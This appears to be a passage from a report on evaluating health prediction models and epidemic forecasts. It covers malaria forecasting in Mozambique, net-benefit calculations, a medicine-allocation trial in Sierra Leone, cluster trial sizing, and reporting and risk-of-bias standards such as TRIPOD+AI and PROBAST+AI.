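The published evidence is better for Mozambique, though it covers other models. In *Infectious disease forecasting to support public health* (2025), Yaari, Galanti and colleagues combined three general-purpose forecasting methods and tested them on weekly malaria cases in the country's provinces from July 2018 to December 2022. The average error was 16% two weeks ahead and 28% sixteen weeks ahead, compared with 38% when the forecast was the average of the same week in the previous two years. They scored the forecasts on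 old records, which probably included late reports, and did not compare them with a persistence forecast.

The tool deliberately uses no weather data, so it depends only on information the ministry always has. The results suggest that a model without a climate feed can still be useful in Mozambique. The problem with the ministry's earlier model was that it had lost its climate feed and no one had measured the effect.

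### Net benefit

Net benefit weighs correct alarms against false ones, much as the cost comparison for D-MOSS's warnings did.

Suppose a malaria program follows 20 districts for ten months, and outbreaks occur in 20 of these 200 district-months. Responding to a warning costs $20,000. If an outbreak was coming, the response saves $100,000, a net gain of $80,000.

If the probability of an outbreak is p, responding is worthwhile when p × $80,000 is more than (1 − p) × $20,000, which is when p is above 20%. At exactly 20%, the program would respond needlessly four times for each outbreak it caught, and the losses would cancel the gain. The cut-off therefore depends on how bad the program considers a false alarm compared with a missed outbreak.

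Net benefit uses the cut-off to convert false alarms into the same unit as correct ones:

net benefit = (correct alarms − false alarms × cut-off ÷ (1 − cut-off)) ÷ number of district-months

Suppose the model gives 40 warnings at the 20% cut-off, 14 correct and 26 false. Each false alarm cancels a quarter of a correct warning, so the result is 14 − 6.5 = 7.5 outbreaks, and the net benefit is 7.5 ÷ 200 = 0.0375. The program gains $600,000, as much as if it had caught 7.5 outbreaks without any false alarms.

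Never responding has a net benefit of zero. Responding everywhere every month would catch all 20 outbreaks but waste 180 responses, a net loss equivalent to 25 outbreaks. Never warning would again be more accurate than the model, at 90% to 84%.

A useful model also has to beat a simple rule. Suppose a rule that warns whenever last month's cases exceeded the seasonal average gives 13 correct alarms and 37 false ones. The table shows each approach's result in outbreaks, before dividing by 200.

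| Cut-off | Model's correct alarms | Model's false alarms | Model | Simple rule | Respond everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 91 | 14.2 | 11.1 | 10.5 |
| 20% | 14 | 26 | 7.5 | 3.8 | −25 |
| 50% | 7 | 5 | 2.0 | −24 | −160 |

A decision curve plots these results, usually after the division, across a range of cut-offs. It helps when officials disagree about how much false alarms matter. One may think a false alarm trivial and prefer a cut-off of 5%, while another worries about wasted insecticide and wants 50%. In this example the model is the best choice at both cut-offs, so they can adopt it without agreeing on one.

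At 5%, the model does only about a third better than responding everywhere, so a ministry might reasonably prefer the simpler policy.

### Fixed supply cycles

The calculation assumes that a response can start in time. But a national program may buy bed nets and insecticide on schedules fixed years ahead, so a warning four weeks before an outbreak wouldn't change the delivery date.

Suppose the insecticide arrives late and prevents only half the damage. Each correct alarm then saves $50,000, or $30,000 after the cost of the response. The same 40 warnings would gain $420,000 from the correct alarms and lose $520,000 on the false ones, so the program would be better off ignoring the model. The break-even probability would rise from 20% to 40%. If the program responded only to forecasts above 50%, it would still gain $110,000.

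A team choosing a lead time should start with the supply schedule. If spraying teams need ten weeks to get insecticide, a forecast four weeks ahead is useful for moving drugs between clinics but too late for spraying, however accurate it is. Togo's rainfall dashboard fits the existing schedule because its users plan drug campaigns in advance, which may partly explain why it went into use before the malaria forecasts.

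### Alarms that prevent the outbreak

A good response to an outbreak warning can make a correct prediction look wrong, as with the children whose nurses gave them oxygen early. If a prompt response prevented seven of the 14 outbreaks correctly predicted at the 20% cut-off, those seven alarms would look false.

| | Nobody responds | Response prevents seven outbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 40 | 40 |
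| Warnings followed by an outbreak | 14 | 7 |
| PPV | 35% | 17.5% |
| Outbreaks without a warning | 6 | 6 |
| Sensitivity | 70% | 54% |

The model is as good as before and the program has prevented seven outbreaks, but the model's scores make it look much worse. A manager who judged it by the records might switch it off. District staff might also stop trusting it, since a prevented outbreak and a false alarm look the same to people in a village.

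Retraining can do more harm. The new data will include districts that had heavy rain and rising cases but no outbreak, because teams sprayed there. A model without spraying data will learn that those conditions are less dangerous and give fewer warnings. If teams then don't spray, the outbreaks will return. Rwanda's modeling team includes spraying coverage among its inputs, partly to keep the model from attributing the effect of spraying to climate.

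A silent test for a season before launch avoids this problem. After launch, the health service should record what it did about each warning and when. It can then compare outbreaks in districts just above the cut-off, which got a response, with outbreaks in districts just below it, which did not. If the forecast risk was 21% in one group and 19% in the other, a large difference in outbreaks probably comes from the response. Few districts will be that close to the cut-off in one season, so the comparison may need several years.

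### Watching for decay

A model's predictions can also actually get worse. A data feed may stop, clinics may change how they report, or new bed nets may weaken the link between rain and malaria. Recurring local validation can detect such declines in patient-level models, and forecasts need similar checks.

Nobody can score a three-month forecast issued in January until April, and late reports may delay a reliable score until May or June. Software can check the inputs much sooner, confirming on the day of each run that rainfall data arrived for every district, that the values differ from last week's and that the usual share of clinics reported. Such a check would have caught Mozambique's broken climate feed in the week it stopped.

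When the scores arrive, the program should compare them with a baseline's scores from the same months. Yaari and colleagues found that their long-range forecasts were poor in several provinces in 2020 and 2021, when malaria departed most from its historical pattern. Covid-19 restrictions may have changed illness and reporting, and in Cabo Delgado, a province with an armed insurgency, 20% of districts stopped reporting. A seasonal average also does badly in such years. If the model and the baseline both do badly, the year was probably unusual, but if only the model does, staff should look for a fault in it or its inputs.

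Successful responses can also lower the model's scores by preventing the cases it predicted, so staff should look separately at warnings that led to no response. If fewer of these come true than before, prevention can't be the reason. The comparison is imperfect because districts that failed to respond may also report cases badly.

The program should also decide beforehand what it will do if the model fails. With Chap, the seasonal baseline is already installed, so staff can fall back on it while they investigate. They also need to save every forecast as issued, with its date and model version, so that it can be scored later.

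### Medicine deliveries in Sierra Leone

In Sierra Leone, researchers and the government have tested a complete service, from data to deliveries, though it predicts medicine demand rather than illness (Chung, Bayoh and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning*). The country gives free medicines to pregnant women and young children, delivering them to clinics once a quarter. Officials estimated that about 42% of clinics' requests went unfilled, while some clinics had more than they could use.

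The researchers trained a random forest on monthly consumption records from DHIS2. Each clinic had at most 37 months of records for any product, so they trained the model on data from all clinics together. For clinics with poor records, the method pulled the forecast toward an estimate based on the number of people living nearby. This helps counter the cycle in which stock-outs lead to smaller deliveries. They also gave extra weight in training to clinics that were likely to run short. Another program then divided the national stock among clinics to minimize the expected unmet demand.

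The government chose five of the country's 16 districts by a randomized schedule and used the tool there for deliveries covering June to August 2023. Chung and colleagues compared 312 clinics in those districts with 746 in the other 11, weighting the comparison clinics so that their earlier trends matched those of the 312.

| Analysis | Change in recorded consumption |
|---|---|
| Main comparison | +19% |
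| Simpler comparison without weights | +21% |
| Pairs of nearby clinics across a district border | +21% |
| Comparison with products that the tool did not allocate | +18% |
| Missing records filled in by three methods | +15% to +27% |

The main result has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 34%, calculated from the published standard error. The p-value is given as below 0.01 in the article's text but below 0.05 in its table. The p-value calculated from the standard error is about 0.012, so the table is right. The evidence for an increase is reasonably good, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

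Only five districts used the tool, and the main comparison covers just one quarter because the government adopted the tool nationwide soon afterwards. The government also set the supplies for the other 11 districts first and gave the remaining stock to the five. This stopped the tool from taking medicines away from the comparison districts, but an unusually large remainder could itself have raised consumption.

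Stock-outs did not fall significantly. Chung and colleagues argue that stock-outs are the wrong target, since a planner could reduce the number of clinics with stock-outs by sending nothing to a few busy ones. They measured consumption of medicines because nobody records the patients a clinic turns away. Higher consumption means that more patients got the medicines they needed, provided that clinics don't hand them out unnecessarily. The study did not measure whether fewer women or children died.

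It also tested the whole package, including the calculations that divided the stock and two training sessions for staff, so it doesn't show how much the forecasts alone contributed. For a ministry, testing the package is more useful. District pharmacists could override the tool but mostly followed it, and the overlap between its recommendations and the actual deliveries was at least 0.89 on a scale where 1 means identical.

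The service also required little from the health system. It kept the quarterly deliveries and used data that clinics already reported, and its server costs $30 a month. An earlier project to digitize Sierra Leone's medical supply data and allow more frequent restocking had reached about 8% of facilities after five years.

### Trials that measure health

To find out whether a prediction tool saves lives, researchers have to compare people whose health workers use it with similar people whose health workers don't. The Malawian pneumonia study and the Kenyan test of Smart Triage measured how well the models predicted, not whether children did better when nurses used them.

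For a patient-level tool, researchers usually have to randomize whole clinics, because a nurse who has learned to look for certain signs with one child will look for them with the next. This makes trials much larger. Children at the same clinic share its staff and drugs, so each extra child adds less information than a child from somewhere else. The number of patients has to grow by this factor:

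design effect = 1 + (patients per clinic − 1) × intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation measures how alike patients at the same clinic are. Suppose that 5% of sick children die and researchers hope a tool will lower this to 4%. A trial that randomizes individual children would need about 13,500 of them to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the trial instead randomizes clinics that each enroll 500 children, and the intraclass correlation is 0.01, the design effect is about 6, so the trial would need about 81,000 children at more than 160 clinics.

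Few research budgets could cover a trial large enough to detect a difference in deaths, so trials often measure something more common, such as whether severely ill children get oxygen sooner. This is good evidence of a benefit if earlier oxygen is known to save lives, but weaker evidence if the tool also draws nurses away from other patients.

Trials of outbreak warnings can't rely on reported cases, because a warning that brings test kits to a district also raises the number of cases reported there. Researchers need another outcome, such as infections found by a household survey in every district.

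A ministry can make such a trial cheaper by randomizing the order in which districts get the service, as Sierra Leone did. Mozambique has loaded climate data for all 161 of its districts but has not yet put its forecasts into operation. If it chose the starting order by lottery, the districts still waiting could serve as a comparison group.

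## Reporting and appraisal standards

Most ministries and hospitals have to decide whether to use a model before anyone has run such a trial, and their main evidence is often a published paper. A reporting guideline lists the facts the paper should contain. A risk-of-bias tool is a set of questions for judging whether those facts make the reported accuracy believable.

A paper can do well on reporting standards and badly on appraisal standards. If researchers state that they duplicated rare cases before splitting their data, they have reported that step completely, but their test score is still unreliable.

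### What a paper should report

TRIPOD+AI is the main reporting guideline for patient-level models. Collins and colleagues published it in April 2024 to replace a 2015 version, and it covers regression as well as machine learning. It has 27 items, divided into 52 sub-items. These matter most where data are scarce:

| Subject | Items | What the authors should state |
|---|---|---|
| Data source | 5a, 5b | Where the data came from, how representative they are, and the start and end dates |
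| Outcome | 8a | How and when someone assessed it, and whether the method was the same for all social groups |
| Sample size | 10 | Why it was large enough, separately for building and testing the model |
| Missing data | 11 | How they handled gaps, and why they left out any records |
| External validation | 16, 20c | How the test data differ from the training data |
| Calibration | 12e, 12f, 24 | Which performance measures they used, and the results of any recalibration |

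Under item 27a, developers should also explain what a user should do when an input is missing or unreliable, for example because a clinic's only pulse oximeter is broken.

These are rules about disclosure. A study without external validation can comply by stating that it only develops a model. Item 12e lists calibration as an example of a performance measure, so on a literal reading, researchers who calculated only an AUC can comply by saying so. Collins and colleagues want researchers to say when a fact is unknown. An honest researcher using the Kaggle stroke table would have to write that nobody knows who the patients were, and most reviewers would probably read no further.

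### Judging the risk of bias

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) updates a 2019 tool for judging prediction studies. Its 34 questions, 16 on how developers built the model and 18 on how they tested it, cover the patients and data sources, the inputs, the outcome and the analysis. A reviewer answers each question on a scale from "yes" to "no", or with "no information", and then rates the risk of bias in each area as low, high or unclear. Separate questions on building and testing are useful because a model can be built well but tested badly, or the reverse.

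Appraising the Malawian pneumonia study takes a lot of judgment, although several questions are easy to answer. Health workers would have the inputs when they needed a prediction, the test children came from a different period than the training children, and the researchers reported calibration as well as AUC.

Reviewers check whether the people who determined the outcome knew the model's inputs. In this test, research assistants only recorded which children had been admitted to hospital, but the staff who decided on admission probably considered breathing and temperature, which are also inputs to the model. The AUC may therefore overstate how well the model detects serious illness. Reviewers also check whether the sample was large enough. The test had 55 admissions, and a common rule of thumb is 100. Depending on how strict they are, reviewers may or may not rate this test at high risk of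 bias.

Reviews published in 2026 have used the tool in different ways:

- *Sepsis:* The team behind *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis* rated an area as high risk if the answer to any question was "no" or "probably no". Moons and colleagues state that a single "no" should not lead to a high rating automatically.
- *Lymphatic filariasis:* Konuganti and colleagues used the 2019 version and counted a study as high risk overall if any area was high or unclear. All 26 studies were high or unclear for their analysis.
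- *Preeclampsia:* The team behind *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* also kept the older tool. Many of its studies left out so much that the newer one would have produced results "dominated by underreporting rather than demonstrated bias".

The share of studies "at high risk of bias" is therefore hard to compare between reviews. The preeclampsia team's difficulty also shows why both reporting and appraisal standards are necessary. A reviewer can't judge whether data leaked if a paper doesn't describe how the data were split.

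### Standards for epidemic forecasts

Forecasts of case numbers have their own reporting guideline, EPIFORGE. *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research* (Pollett, Johansson and colleagues, 2021) sets out its 19 items, which the team drew up with a panel of 46 modelers and users of forecasts. Forecasters should state whether they worked in real time or on past data (item 4), where the data came from (item 5) and how they filled gaps (item 7). They should describe the validation, including its time span and how many models they tried at each stage (item 10). Where possible, they should compare the results with a benchmark, such as a seasonal average (item 12).

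An editor using this list would have noticed that the Ethiopian malaria paper doesn't give the years of its data. Forecasters should also present their uncertainty (item 14), but no item requires them to check whether their ranges contain the true counts as often as stated. The Bangladeshi neural network's 80% ranges could therefore have met the guideline, even though they contained the true count less than a quarter of the time.

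Authors may also choose their own benchmark if they justify it. Pollett and colleagues mention a model based on last week's count as a common-sense check, which the D-MOSS evaluation lacked.

### Early clinical use and WHO's overview

Once a tool is used with patients, its developers also need to know whether nurses understand its warnings and what happens when it is wrong. Vasey and colleagues published DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline for this stage, in 2022. According to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, DECIDE-AI focuses on clinical usefulness, safety, human factors and preparation for larger trials.

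*AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reproduces the checklist, which has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones. Authors who use it describe, for example, current practice, the intended users and where the tool fits into a patient's care. It would apply to a first trial run of Smart Triage with Kenyan nurses. For a later randomized trial, researchers would use SPIRIT-AI to write the plan and CONSORT-AI to report the results, including the tool's errors.

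WHO calls its *Regulatory considerations on artificial intelligence for health* (2023) an overview, not guidance or policy, but the document is firmer on external validation than the checklists are. WHO says developers should show that a system works on independent data that represent the people and place where it will be used, and that regulators who rely on another country's approval could repeat the test locally.

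According to WHO, results from rich countries may not apply in poorer ones, because a disease may be more or less common there and the software may be used differently. In a rich country the software usually assists a specialist who can overrule it, while in a poor one it may replace a specialist the clinic doesn't have.

### Gaps in the standards

The table shows how well the three standards for building and testing a model cover the failures described in earlier sections. The ratings are the author's own reading of the items, not an official comparison, and some are debatable. "Covered" means that authors should disclose the problem or reviewers should look for it. "Partly" means that the items address it only in general terms or in some cases.

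| Failure | TRIPOD+AI | PROBAST+AI | EPIFORGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown data origin | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Changing reporting rates | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Late revisions to the data | Absent | Partly | Partly |
| Wrong diagnoses | Partly | Covered | Partly |
| No simple baseline | Partly | Partly | Covered |
| Too few events | Covered | Covered | Partly |
| No local recalibration | Partly | Partly | Absent |

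The standards are weakest on the items that matter most for routine surveillance data. TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI deal with patients' records, where missing data usually means a blank temperature or weight. Forecasters who follow EPIFORGE should mention uneven data collection as a weakness (item 17), but one sentence would meet that item, even if it gave no monthly reporting rates.

EPIFORGE also encourages forecasters to publish their forecasts with a date stamp (item 16), which proves that they issued them before the outcome was known. But the stamp doesn't cover the case counts behind the forecast, so it doesn't show whether a back-test used corrected data. Google's covid-19 forecasts were back-tested on corrected data, and they would meet item 4 as long as the developers called them retrospective.

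Forecasters could close much of this gap with little effort by stating the reporting rate for the training and test periods and the date they downloaded the counts. A ministry could require both from anyone who asks for its DHIS2 data.

The standards only partly cover recalibration because they require authors to describe it only if they did it. The Kenyan researchers who tested Smart Triage found that its predictions were about three times too high, and their report would still have been complete if they had stopped there without recalibrating. The lack of baseline comparisons is the easiest gap to close, since software such as Chap can run a baseline alongside every model.

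### Do researchers follow them?

There is little evidence yet about compliance with the current guidelines. A scoring system for TRIPOD+AI appeared only in December 2025, in *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline*. Compliance with earlier standards was poor. The 2024 review *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines’ Adherence in Nephrology* concluded that most clinical studies of AI did not meet the requirements at the time, and Collins and colleagues cite many reviews that found key details missing.

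*Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI* (López Medina, Oliveros-Navarro and colleagues, July 2026) reviewed 46 documents that offer guidance on evaluating or reporting clinical AI. Of these, 88% were aimed at research rather than clinical use. Only 15.9% included clinical measures such as predictive values or calibration, and 11.4% met the reviewers' standard for rigor, which required independent external data and attention to how researchers had collected the data.

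These figures describe the guidance, not whether researchers follow it. They also make the guidance look worse than it is. The 46 documents include an ethical framework for society at large and an introduction to AI in dermatology, neither of which would be expected to set rules for validation. A checklist for writing up a study will also fail a test of whether it requires researchers to validate their model at a second hospital. The review does show that researchers looking for instructions on external validation will usually find partial ones.

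There may also be too many instructions. In a 2022 study, one of the 46 documents, Lu and colleagues found 220 different items in 15 reporting guidelines. They checked those items against the documentation of 12 models from Epic Systems, a large American supplier of medical records software, and found gaps in the information on reliability and fairness.

It is even less certain whether standards change practice. Pollett and colleagues write that reporting has improved where journals demand completed checklists, but they cite evidence largely from clinical trials, which have had such checklists for much longer. That evidence includes a comparison of trial reports from 2000 and 2006, which can't separate the effect of a checklist from general improvement over those years.

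The first TRIPOD guideline for reporting prediction models came out in 2015, and a decade later the reviews described earlier still found external validation in no more than about one study in seven. This is weak evidence that the guideline failed, because some of the studies reviewed are older than it. TRIPOD also governs what studies disclose, so it can't be expected to produce the new data that external validation requires.

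### Researchers with data from one hospital

Strict standards could exclude researchers who work where data are scarce. A team at a district hospital in Malawi may have no second hospital that records the same inputs and no money to trace patients, while a university in Europe can use a large database. WHO acknowledges that representative validation data are hard to get in many low- and middle-income countries, and that poor access to diagnosis makes the recorded outcomes less reliable. If journals rejected every model without an external test, most research on predicting illness in African children would come from outside Africa.

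The way experts drew up the standards adds to the suspicion. Of the 200 people who answered the final survey for TRIPOD+AI, 123 were in Europe, 56 in North America and one in Africa.

The usual reply is that a modest, honestly labeled claim meets the standards. Suppose the Malawian team has records of 600 children, 40 of whom died. It can report a bootstrap AUC of 0.78, with an interval of about 0.69 to 0.87, and state that nobody has tested the model elsewhere and that it isn't ready for use. This is acceptable under TRIPOD+AI. Most of the other items, such as the dates of the records, the number of deaths and the share of values missing, require little except candor. Pollett and colleagues similarly note that admitted weaknesses don't necessarily make a forecast less credible.

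This reply works well for reporting guidelines but less well for risk-of-bias tools. Moons and colleagues allow reviewers to rate a model as having a low risk of bias without external data, but only if its developers used a large dataset and tested the model internally. A dataset with forty deaths would not qualify. They also distinguish bias from imprecision, since a small, careful test gives a wide range but not a systematically wrong answer. Yet one of their questions is about sample size, so reviewers who treat every "no" as high risk, as the sepsis team did, would put the Malawian researchers in the same category as a team that trained its model on its test data.

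The fair solution is to publish small studies but keep their models out of clinics until someone has tested them further, because a wrong prediction harms a child just as much when the researchers had little money. It makes more sense for funders to pay for a second dataset for that testing than for reviewers to treat it as unnecessary.

### Regulators and funders

These standards are not laws, and low- and middle-income countries have no common rule for prediction models. WHO notes that some countries have no dedicated regulator for medical devices and that others rely on decisions made abroad. In those countries, a developer may face no local review. Where regulators exist, they are more likely to examine software that diagnoses patients than a forecast that advises a malaria program, although a bad forecast can affect far more people.

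Moons and colleagues propose that funders require grant holders to follow the quality criteria in PROBAST+AI, and that regulators use the tool when they review medical software. Their proposal is not evidence that any funder or regulator has done so. Rules for particular products can be more concrete, such as WHO's procedure for setting local thresholds for tuberculosis X-ray software.

A ministry without a regulator could still test products itself. WHO suggests that national bodies keep a dataset hidden from developers and score each product on it before buying, as Britain's health service has done for some common uses. The ministry would have to replace the records periodically so developers can't gradually fit their products to the test.
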